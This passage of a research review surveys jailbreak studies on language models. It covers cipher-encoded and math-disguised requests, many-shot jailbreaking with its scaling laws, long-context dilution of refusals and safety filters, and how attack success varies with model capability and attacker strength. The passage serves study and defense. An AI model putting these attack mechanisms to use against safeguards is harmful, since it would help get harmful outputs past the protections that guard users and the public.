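*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) reports that in several experiments, systems that were better at recovering a hidden meaning were often also more likely to produce a plan for the hidden task. But the two don't always go together. Nguyen and colleagues tried five common codes from the earlier research on three newer models. The success rates were between 0% and 16% on OpenAI's o4-mini, between 0% and 1.6% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between 44% and 56% on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Stronger reasoning alone evidently doesn't prevent these attacks from working, and safety training is a plausible reason for the difference between models.

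The low rates on Claude probably don't come from an inability to read the codes. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models only to decode text in nine codes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the predecessor of the model Nguyen and colleagues tested, was nearly perfect on three. GPT-4o did well on two, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large failed on most, and no model did well on the other six.

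Maskey and colleagues then compared how well models decoded harmless and harmful text. With one code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of the harmless texts exactly, but only 64% of the harmful instructions. A score that gives credit for partly correct decoding fell by the same amount, which suggests that the model often declined to decode the harmful text at all, so its refusals extended at least partly to coded text. GPT-4o's rate of exact decoding across the four easier codes fell much less, from 48% to 42%. The harmless texts also differed from the harmful ones in length and style, which may explain some of these gaps.

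Disguises can also rely on a model's mathematical ability. For *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) rewrote 159 harmful requests as math problems in three ways and gave each model one try. The table compares the results for plain requests with the average over the three disguises for six of the eight models they tested.

| Model | Plain request | Mathematical disguise |
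|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 22.0% | 35.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 61.6% |

Vicuna, an older open model with no explicit safety training, gave the largest number of harmful answers to plain requests. When the requests were disguised, it gave fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably because it often couldn't follow the mathematics. A tester who looked only at the disguised requests might conclude that Vicuna was the safer model.

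GPT-5 was far more resistant than the older GPT-4o mini, but Gemini 3 Flash was no better than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of OpenAI's improvement may come from an input filter that blocks some requests about biology and weapons before they reach GPT-5. GPT-5 is also larger than GPT-4o mini, but GPT-5 mini did about as well as GPT-5, with an average of 23.5%.

New codes continue to become usable as models improve. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes an attack that yielded only gibberish on weaker models but worked on some stronger ones.

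### How much ability a coded request costs the model

Even when a model accepts a coded request, the effort of decoding can make its answer worse. This accounts for part of the difference that Zhu and colleagues found across five benchmarks between Claude Haiku 4.5, with its average loss of 33.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort, with 7.7%. Of their 28 jailbreaks, 19 used codes. They calculated each loss relative to the model's normal accuracy:

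$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}.$$

Haiku 4.5 lost 20.4 percentage points of accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 7.1. Opus 4.6 is the stronger model and also used more reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed to its smaller loss.

Losses from role-play and other jailbreaks without codes dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model up, Sonnet 4, and then stayed below 10%. Losses from complex codes shrank more gradually as the models improved. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues examined how Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had worked through GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Decoding success correlated with accuracy on the questions (0.793), and Opus 4.5 could read four codes that Haiku 4.5 could not, so much of Haiku 4.5's loss came from failing to read the question.

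Difficulty reading the coded requests explained only part of the loss in performance. Averaged over all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but 12.0% on a biology test that mainly requires recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complex jailbreak may use some of the capacity that the model needs to reason about the question, though they didn't test this directly.

These figures measure the quality of the model's answers, not its willingness to give them. The questions came from ordinary benchmarks, so a model that answers one in code hasn't necessarily answered something it should have refused.

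### Behavior lost or a gap newly reachable

A capability gain has damaged safety behavior if the new model complies with requests that the old one understood and refused. If the old model couldn't read the requests, the gain didn't remove any refusals and only let users exploit a gap in safety behavior that already existed.

Most of the evidence from coded requests points to a gap in what safety training covers. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, neither GPT-3.5 Turbo nor GPT-4 gave an unsafe answer to requests about crime in plain language, the form that safety training covers best. GPT-3.5 Turbo also seems to have complied with most of the coded requests it could read. Coded requests had a low success rate against it mainly because it read them poorly, whereas GPT-4 could read them well.

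Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off gives better evidence than comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, which are separate models with different training. Turning on the reasoning mode can't erase anything Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned in safety training, but it still made the harder codes more effective, so the model's refusals must already have been unreliable on such requests.

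The most direct test would be to teach a weak model a code using only harmless text, then see whether it refuses harmful requests in that code. He et al. taught Llama 3.1 8B to read new codes, but they used a kind of adversarial training that can defeat a model's safeguards. Their experiment shows that the model's internal signals registered harm once it could read the codes, but not whether its original refusals would have extended to them.

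In one case, the change looks more like a loss of safety behavior. Harmful answers to plain requests rose from 4.4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 16.4% with Gemini 3 Flash (from about 7 of the 159 requests to about 26). Both models can read plain English, so a new reading ability can't explain the rise. The cause is uncertain because Google may have changed what it wants the model to refuse, and Zhang and colleagues relied on a single automated judge. The two models' averages on the disguised requests differed by less than three points, so a tester who used only those requests would have missed the change.

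## Experiments with many examples and very long prompts

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) note in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that context windows grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, enough for several novels. This capability gain can expose a model to new attacks. But if a developer only raises the limit on prompt length, the model's weights stay the same, so testing it with direct requests will give the same result as before.

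### Many-shot jailbreaking

Anil and colleagues made the first full study of many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that needs a long context window. The prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model continues the pattern through in-context learning.

The researchers tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, and the small open model Mistral 7B. Most experiments used Claude 2.0. Some prompts ended with a harmful request, for example about weapons or disinformation. Others ended with a yes-or-no question about malign personality traits, or with a harmless question that a jailbroken model would answer with an insult.

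The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256. For the harmful requests, the success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to produce the unwanted behavior in all five models. Some members of the team also ran the attack on HarmBench requests with separate code, and it succeeded more often against Claude 2.0 than any other attack in that benchmark.

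### The power law

Counting harmful answers doesn't reveal much when an attack almost never succeeds. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on a harmful answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer. The loss falls as the answer becomes more likely, even if the answer is still too rare to turn up in a test. With $n$ examples in the prompt, the average loss followed a power law:

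$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

$C$ sets the starting point, and a higher value means that the harmful answer is less likely when there are few examples. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how quickly the model learns from further examples. $K$ is a floor that the loss approaches but never goes below. If $K$ is zero, the attacker can bring the loss down to a target $L$ with

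$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

examples. The table gives this number for four invented models and a target loss of 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%.

| Invented model | $C$ | $\alpha$ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Same model after more safety training | 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Model that learns faster from examples | 8 | 0.6 | 32 |
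| Model that learns more slowly from examples | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |

Doubling $C$ quadruples the number of examples needed, but the attack still works on any model that accepts a prompt of that length. Lowering the exponent $\alpha$ is a much better defense. If $\alpha$ were zero, extra examples would make no difference.

Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned from examples to do harmless tasks, including answering trivia and commonsense questions. They concluded that the attack probably uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers may struggle to block the attack without weakening that useful ability.

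The link to capability is clearest in their comparison of five model sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. On many tasks the larger models had larger exponents, so they tended to need fewer harmful examples. This corresponds to moving from the first row of the table to the third. Making a model better at learning from examples could therefore make it easier to jailbreak, even if its refusals of plain requests stayed the same.

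### Why more safety training may only delay the attack

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised $C$ without lowering $\alpha$. They then trained models specifically to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples. This also raised $C$, but $\alpha$ barely changed and the floor $K$ didn't shift significantly.

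How much a higher $C$ helps depends on the context window. Suppose the original model in the table has room for 100 examples. Extra safety training raises the number needed from 64 to 256, so the attack no longer fits in the prompt. If the developer later expands the window to hold 1,000 examples, the attack fits again. Testers who checked only the old prompt length would wrongly conclude that safety behavior had survived the change. Attackers can also combine many examples with another jailbreak, which lowers $C$ and reduces the number of examples they need.

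Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation for this pattern. In their account, a model starts with some initial belief about which behavior a prompt calls for, then updates it with each example. In a simplified version with one harmful and one safe behavior, the odds of the harmful one after $n$ examples are

$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times r^n,$$

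where $r$ is how many times more likely each example is under the harmful behavior than under the safe one. Let $r$ be 2. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, they become even after about 10 examples. Safety training that lowers the initial odds to 1 in a million delays this to about 20 examples.

The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The training lowered the initial probability of harmful behavior, but enough examples in the prompt still brought the behavior back. The researchers also trained small models from scratch on artificial data. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning changed these models' initial probabilities but left intact what they had learned about the unwanted behavior. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their initial probabilities shifted.

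The power law and the Bayesian law give different forecasts of how many examples an attacker needs. A higher $C$ multiplies that number in the power law, while lower initial odds add to it in the Bayesian law. Both laws and two other formulas fit the data about equally well on seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that models use Bayesian reasoning. The uncertainty about which law is right matters most when developers extrapolate from short prompts to a much longer context window.

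### Defenses that worked better

Later work suggests that training might change the exponent. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response. Panickssery had also worked on the original study.

According to one automated judge, the share of appropriate answers to prompts with 48 examples of insulting behavior rose from 4% before this training to 100% afterwards. On one set of harmful requests, the share rose from 56% to 98%. On three of the four test sets, additional examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. The model still learned a harmless task from examples in the prompt as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests.

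Ackerman and Panickssery credit their success to training examples that varied the format of the attack. Without these, the model did not generalize beyond its training set. But they tested prompts of at most 8,192 tokens. On the fourth test set, extra examples still had some effect, and the researchers projected that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 examples, or roughly 32,000 tokens, which is far fewer than many current models accept.

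They also tested a filter that removes the markers separating the user's words from the model's. An attacker can imitate these markers, but the untrained model often resisted the imitations, partly because it couldn't interpret them. A more capable model might interpret them, just as stronger models can read codes that weaker ones can't. A developer who tested this filter only on a weak model could overestimate how well it would protect a successor.

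Changing the prompt can make these attacks less effective without retraining the model. In the original study, an attack with 205 examples succeeded on 61% of requests related to deception. When Anil and colleagues put warnings before and after the user's text, the rate fell to 2%. Putting examples of refusals at the start of the prompt instead reduced it only to 54%. They did not measure how the warnings affected ordinary use. They also used a fixed attack, so the result may not hold against an adaptive one.

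*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding a single example of a refusal to the end of the prompt. The tests covered models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Gemini, the prompts averaged 5,330 tokens, about 0.5% of its 1-million-token limit, so the tests can't show whether the defense would hold if an attacker filled the context window.

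### When the added text is harmless or meaningless

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that many-shot attacks often still worked when harmless text replaced the harmful examples. If a model learns to comply from the harmful examples, replacing them should have stopped the attack. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 on 50 requests that models refused when the prompt contained no examples, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

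The researchers first filled the same amount of space with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. The attack success rate depended mainly on the length of the prompt, not the number of examples. They then tried harmless questions and answers, ordinary prose, and meaningless placeholder text. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless text was comparable or better. As prompts got longer, the success rate often rose, fell and then rose again near the maximum length, instead of rising steadily as the power law would predict.

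However, most of these prompts also contained an instruction meant to weaken the model's refusals. When the instruction was harmless instead, the models generally resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The experiments therefore mainly show that long text can make another jailbreak more effective, not that meaningless text alone defeats safety training at any length. With only 50 requests, a success rate near 50% is also uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

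Before instruction training, harmful examples made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to give harmful answers, while harmless examples did not. After training, the model was more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported using supervised fine-tuning to defend Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaks. The change may have occurred because this fine-tuning covered harmful examples but not other kinds of long prompt.

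### When refusals fail before other abilities

A long prompt can also make a model perform worse, so fewer refusals may not lead to more harm. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore measured both how often models failed to refuse and how often they gave a harmful answer. They combined 80 HarmBench requests with long passages of harmless text. The table compares the attack success rate with and without this text, and with a many-shot attack.

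| Model | Without long text | With long harmless text | Many-shot attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

On Llama and Qwen, safety behavior decayed faster than the ability to carry out the task. The models refused less often but could still produce harmful answers. The increase on Gemini is about five requests, so it could be due to chance.

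Mistral 7B was the exception. It refused less often as the text grew longer, but it didn't give more harmful answers. Shah and colleagues think the long text reduced its ability to complete the tasks. The attack success rate alone wouldn't show the drop in refusals. A successor that handled long text better could give harmful answers in more of the cases where it didn't refuse.

The results also show that testers need more than one kind of long prompt. Gemini was more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking than the other three models, but long harmless text had little effect on it. Mistral was more vulnerable to long harmless text than to many-shot jailbreaking.

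Shah and colleagues found that irrelevant text had much less effect than text related to the request, which seems to conflict with the results for meaningless text. The difference may come from the extra instruction or the longer prompts that Kim and colleagues used. Neither study varied all of these factors together, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, studied agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to harmful and harmless tasks that the models could complete without it. The effects differed widely:

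- GPT-4.1 nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without filler and 40% with 200,000 random tokens. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%.
- Grok 4 Fast initially refused about 80% of harmful tasks. The paper's summary puts the rate at about 10% with 200,000 tokens, though its results section describes a fall of only half. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 lost about 10 percentage points on harmless tasks. It refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of filler, then more often near its maximum length.
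- GPT-5 kept a very high refusal rate throughout, but the researchers tested it on harmless tasks only with up to 10,000 tokens of filler.

GPT-4.1 nano refused more often, but Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, so the increase does not necessarily mean better safety behavior. Grok refused less often but was no more useful to an attacker, because it could no longer complete the tasks. Testers who report only refusals could misjudge both models.

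### Three causes of weaker refusals

These experiments point to three causes, which can act together. A model may learn harmful behavior from examples, encounter a kind of prompt that its safety training didn't cover, or handle long text badly. The table shows how testers could tell these causes apart if only one were acting.

| Cause | Harmful examples versus harmless text of equal length | Ordinary tasks at that length |
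|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples | Harmful examples weaken refusals more | Performance holds up |
| Distance from the safety training data | Either can weaken refusals | Performance holds up |
| General decay over length | Either can disrupt refusals | Performance falls |

Learning from examples is the best explanation for the results on Claude 2.0. In one experiment by Anil and colleagues, the attack failed when all the examples came from one category of harm and the final request came from another, so length alone evidently wasn't enough. Harmless tasks follow similar power laws, which also supports this explanation.

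Shah and colleagues suggest that safety training usually pairs a request with an immediate refusal, so a long prompt may be unlike the training data. This hypothesis fits the results on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B better than the idea that the models learned harmful behavior from the prompt or lost capability. The added text was harmless, and the models were still capable enough to give more harmful answers. Training the same models to refuse in long harmless contexts would test the hypothesis directly.

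A general decline in performance accounts for much of the change in Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1 nano, which also got worse at harmless tasks. It can't explain why their refusal rates moved in opposite directions. Differences in safety training may be responsible, but different providers served the two models and may have added their own filters.

Capability gains should affect each cause differently. Better in-context learning could strengthen many-shot attacks. Better handling of long text should reduce general decay, but it could also restore a model's ability to complete harmful tasks that it no longer refuses. A developer would need to extend safety training along with the context window to prevent that.

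### Long prompts in newer systems

A filter that works on short prompts may not protect a system with a long context window. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 safety filters on unsafe content surrounded by increasing amounts of harmless text. WildGuard, an open filter, caught 86% of unsafe content in prompts of about 250 tokens but only 0.09% at 32,000. The detection rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b fell much less, from 84% to 69%.

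Part of the decline came from dilution, because the unsafe content made up a smaller share of the prompt, and the rest came from length itself. As prompts grew, one of Nvidia's reasoning filters went from recognizing 89% of safe text to 99%, but its detection of unsafe text fell from 77% to 15%. It had apparently become biased toward labeling text safe. If a developer extends a model's context window but keeps a filter like this, the system can become easier to attack even if the model's own refusals don't change.

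*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined harmful aims that a model has to piece together from information scattered through a long prompt. Two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model refused every request when the text stated the harmful aim explicitly, but were less reliable when they had to infer it. They failed to recognize some harmful aims they could work out, even though safety training had raised their refusal rates on harmless requests to 41.2% and 36.4%, from 1.6% for the original model.

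Long interactions need similar attention even when nobody has written a long attack prompt. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates for risks that emerge gradually over a conversation. OpenAI also paused internal deployment of a long-running model after incidents with it, and concluded that safety evaluations should reflect the length of real use.

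## Comparisons of robustness across models of different capability

Attacks that use coded requests or very long prompts each depend on the model having a particular ability. Other researchers have looked for a general trend by attacking many models and plotting attack success against model size or test scores. They disagree about whether more capable models are harder to attack.

### Early comparisons

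At Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers try to make a chat assistant behave badly. They collected 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, and tested four versions at each size:

- a plain language model
- a model with a prompt full of examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
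- a model that wrote 16 answers and showed the crowdworker only the two that a scoring model ranked least harmful
- a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

According to the scoring model, the versions trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as their size increased, while the other three showed no trend. But the crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any version. The automated score may overstate the robustness of the larger models, because reinforcement learning had rewarded them for raising the same kind of score. The human ratings were also not very reliable. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again, their agreement on which had succeeded was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

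The example prompt gave no clear protection, although the team's earlier tests with fixed inputs had suggested that it made models much less toxic.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how closely safety tests track general ability. They combined 12 ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match, and −100% means they are reversed.

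| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong | 81.5% |
| Ordinary language tasks with misleading changes to the text | 65.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | −42.8% |
| Jailbreaks found by a mathematical search | −28.4% |

Higher scores meant safer behavior, so the more capable models were more robust to misleading text but slightly less resistant to jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues later cited this work as evidence that capable models are harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were in the opposite direction.

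The evidence that robustness declines with capability is weak. With 26 models, chance could readily produce any of the correlations except the −42.8%. Safety training also differed between the models. Llama 2 7B Chat, which is known for refusing too much, had a low capability score, while Mixtral 8x22B, from a family with much lighter safety training, scored much higher. A few such models could produce a negative correlation even if capability had no effect on robustness.

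### Size with and without safety training

Howe and colleagues removed much of this confusion by attacking models that had received no safety training. They used ten Pythia models, which share a design and training data but differ in size, and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They turned these into classifiers that sort text into two categories, such as spam and legitimate email. The Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

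Howe and colleagues tested classifiers, whose answers are either right or wrong, so they did not need a judge to decide whether an attack had worked. They scored attacks only on items that a model had first classified correctly, which kept ordinary errors from counting as successful attacks. On a task about judging whether answers were harmless, the smallest Pythia model was right 59% of the time before any attack and the largest 69%. If the researchers had counted every error, an attack that did nothing would have appeared to succeed on 41% of items against the smallest model and 31% against the largest, making the largest model look more robust.

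Larger models without safety training were often, but not consistently, more robust than smaller ones. The main attack used the model's internal signals to search for text that would change its answer. On movie reviews, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task comparing word lengths, size made no apparent difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on two of four tasks.

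The researchers also attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had received safety training. Before the attack, the smallest model refused about 56% of the requests and the largest about 98%. Robustness rose steadily with size even when the researchers counted only the requests each model had initially refused.

Howe and colleagues credit the safety training and think larger models learn more from it. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the chat models were answering requests rather than classifying text, and Alibaba has not fully disclosed how it trained them.

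Their experiments with adversarial training are better controlled. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power to reach the same level of robustness.

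Larger models also generalized better from the training. The researchers trained Pythia models against attack text in one position in the prompt, then moved the text. When it moved only slightly, the large models kept most of their robustness, while the small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it moved to the opposite end of the prompt, no model resisted reliably.

### When attackers and defenders both spend more

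Attackers can also use more computing power. Let $D$ be the computing power a developer spends on adversarial training, and $A$ the amount an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Howe and colleagues found a relationship that was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, which means that

$$A = c\,D^{s}.$$

The exponent $s$ was below 1 for every model size studied. If $s$ is 0.5 and the developer spends four times as much on training, the attacker needs to spend only twice as much to keep the same success rate. If both spend four times as much, the attacker's success rate rises.

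The constant $c$ also matters, and it shifted in the defender's favor as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. Their main evidence for the shift comes from Pythia models classifying spam, so it is weak evidence about modern chatbots. They also tested only one kind of defense, and a way of generating training attacks with less compute could change the exponent.

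### The gap between attacker and target

A language model might become a better attacker by knowing more about people or the world, whereas a search algorithm doesn't. Panfilov and colleagues therefore used language models as both attackers and targets and compared their abilities. They used 22 attackers and 29 targets, and removed the attackers' safety training so that these models would not refuse to attack. The attackers used four methods that imitate human red-teamers, with 50 harmful requests and up to 25 tries at each. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers recorded the success rate of the best method.

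An attacking model's average success rate rose almost linearly with its capability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering, which may mean that these attacks depend on persuasion.

The strongest attacker scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. The highest attack success rate against targets fell gradually as their scores approached that level, then sharply once they surpassed it.

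To describe this curve, Panfilov and colleagues defined the capability gap as

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

where $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, both as fractions. The gap is positive when the attacker is stronger. They then fitted the attack success rate $S$ with

$$\ln\frac{S}{1-S} = k\delta + b.$$

This produces the S-shaped curve, on which success changes slowly when one side is far ahead and quickly when neither is. The median values across most of the targets were $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$.

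They used these values to forecast how often human red-teamers would succeed against targets of different ability, treating a human as an attacker with a score of 89.8%. The formula gives the following success rates.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success for a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The forecast that human red-teamers will struggle once models surpass them assumes that a person attacks the way a language model with the same test score would. But people reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, and they invent new methods. The researchers themselves found that stronger attack methods still worked at larger gaps. A multiple-choice test is also a crude measure of skill at manipulation, especially near the top of its range, where a few questions greatly change $\delta$.

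Four of the 29 targets, three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, were much more robust than their scores predicted. Llama 2 was prone to refusing even harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Heavy safety training can evidently protect a weak model against a strong attacker, though Llama 2 gained some of that protection by being less useful.

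The gap between attacker and target complicates any survival criterion that relies on an adaptive attack. If testers use the same attacker on an old model and a more capable successor, the formula predicts a lower success rate against the successor, but it predicts no change if they upgrade the attacker enough to keep the gap the same. Measuring the current threat requires the best attacker available at each date, while measuring whether the model itself became more resistant requires a fixed attacker. A developer could reasonably report both results.

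It also follows that a released model can become easier to attack without changing at all, because better attackers keep appearing.

### Comparisons in which size gave little protection

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) found no relationship between model size and robustness. Young attacked ten models from eight companies with a system that conducts several conversations at once and drops the unpromising ones. Each model faced the same 100 harmful requests, and the attack succeeded on 83.9% of them across the ten models. The table shows seven of the models, with the total number of calls to the target, the attacker and the judge.

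| Model | Parameters | Attack success | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 100% | 1,392 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 78% | 24,456 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 73% | 24,301 |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 billion | 55% | 13,063 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 100% | 893 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 97% | 4,170 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 42% | 8,658 |

The correlation between model size and attack success was −0.12, which is not statistically significant ($p = 0.74$). With only ten models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.55, so the study can't rule out a substantial benefit from size. Attacks also succeeded at least 96% of the time against six of the ten models, which left little room for differences among them.

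The company that made the model seemed to matter more than its size. Both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models resisted better than several much larger models from other companies. Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same architecture as Kimi K2 but reasons at length before answering, had the lowest rate. Young attributes the 55-point difference between the two to the reasoning. Moonshot AI released them as separate models, though, so further training could account for some of it.

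DeepSeek V3.1 served as the attacker, the main judge and one of the ten targets. A second judge agreed with it on 78.8% of a sample of 500 conversations. When they disagreed, DeepSeek more often rated the answer harmful, so the overall attack success rate may be somewhat too high.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation an attack needs. They compared the chat versions of Qwen2.5 at three sizes, using 200 harmful requests and up to ten steps per attack. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models, with computation in trillions of calculations per request.

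| Attack | Success, 0.5B | Success, 7B | Computing power for 50% success, 0.5B | Computing power for 50% success, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search using the model's internal signals | 99% | 73% | 20.0 | 399.7 |
| Rewriting by another language model | 99% | 97% | 15.5 | 38.9 |
| Ready-made disguises | 99% | 94% | 8.2 | 22.8 |

Exploitability, the average success an attacker gains per unit of computing power, fell 19.7-fold from the smallest model to the largest when the attacker used the search, but only 2.6-fold when the attacker used the ready-made disguises.

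Much of that fall comes from model size. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so running it takes about 15 times as many calculations. Even if it were just as easy to fool, the search would succeed far less often per calculation. The compute needed for the ready-made disguises rises more slowly, partly because it includes a judge that stays the same size. The extra compute is a real burden for an attacker who has to run the model, but it doesn't show that the larger model refuses better. The success rates are better evidence of whether it does, and they suggest a real gain against the search but very little against the attacks that need less compute.

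Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, gave reasoning models a harmless problem but planted a harmful request in the text of their reasoning. They tested three families with models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and in each family the smallest model resisted this attack best.

The small models were the most likely to return to the user's harmless problem, so this result was not due to their being too weak to answer. In related tests without harmful content, larger models were better at recognizing that a planted passage was irrelevant when asked about it directly, but they were more likely to continue with a short passage of this kind when it appeared in their own reasoning. The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures, and in 28 the model had continued in the style of the planted text.

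Yang and colleagues then put almost the same attack in the user's message. They report this comparison for only one family, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, in which the larger models resisted better than the smaller ones. Larger models in this family therefore appear to be more or less robust than smaller ones depending on where the attack is placed. Users can't normally write in a commercial model's reasoning, but a model that searches the web or runs code while it reasons may take in text that someone else has written.

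### Why the results differ

The effect of greater capability on robustness depends a good deal on the type of attack. Greater capability helps when a model has to notice manipulation, but it can make the model more vulnerable to attacks that rely on its tendency to continue the text it is given, such as planted reasoning and the many-shot attacks on the Claude 2.0 family. Safety training can also help against one attack and not another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training on attacks in ordinary language. With the extra training, the attack success rate fell from 98% to 75% for rewriting by another language model, but rose from 36% to 67% for the search, which produces text unlike anything in that training.

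The attacker's strength partly explains why Young's results differ from those of Panfilov and colleagues. Panfilov and colleagues saw the steep fall in attack success only after targets had become more capable than their attackers. Young used a 671-billion-parameter attacker with an effective search method, and few if any of the targets were far more capable than it, so high success against most of them would be expected. The two studies would conflict more seriously if Young had used a weak attacker and still found no trend.

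Differences in safety training can affect robustness more than differences in size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, at successive training stages. Ready-made disguises succeeded on every request before post-training, on 50% after supervised fine-tuning, and on 90% after two further stages. The success rate varied much more across these stages than between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

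Studies also measure capability differently. Young plotted attack success against the number of parameters, which is a poor guide to capability when comparing models from different companies. Panfilov and colleagues used test scores instead. A robustness test can also be too easy or too hard to reveal a trend. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of 22 models refused every request under one well-known jailbreak, so they averaged the results of three jailbreaks.

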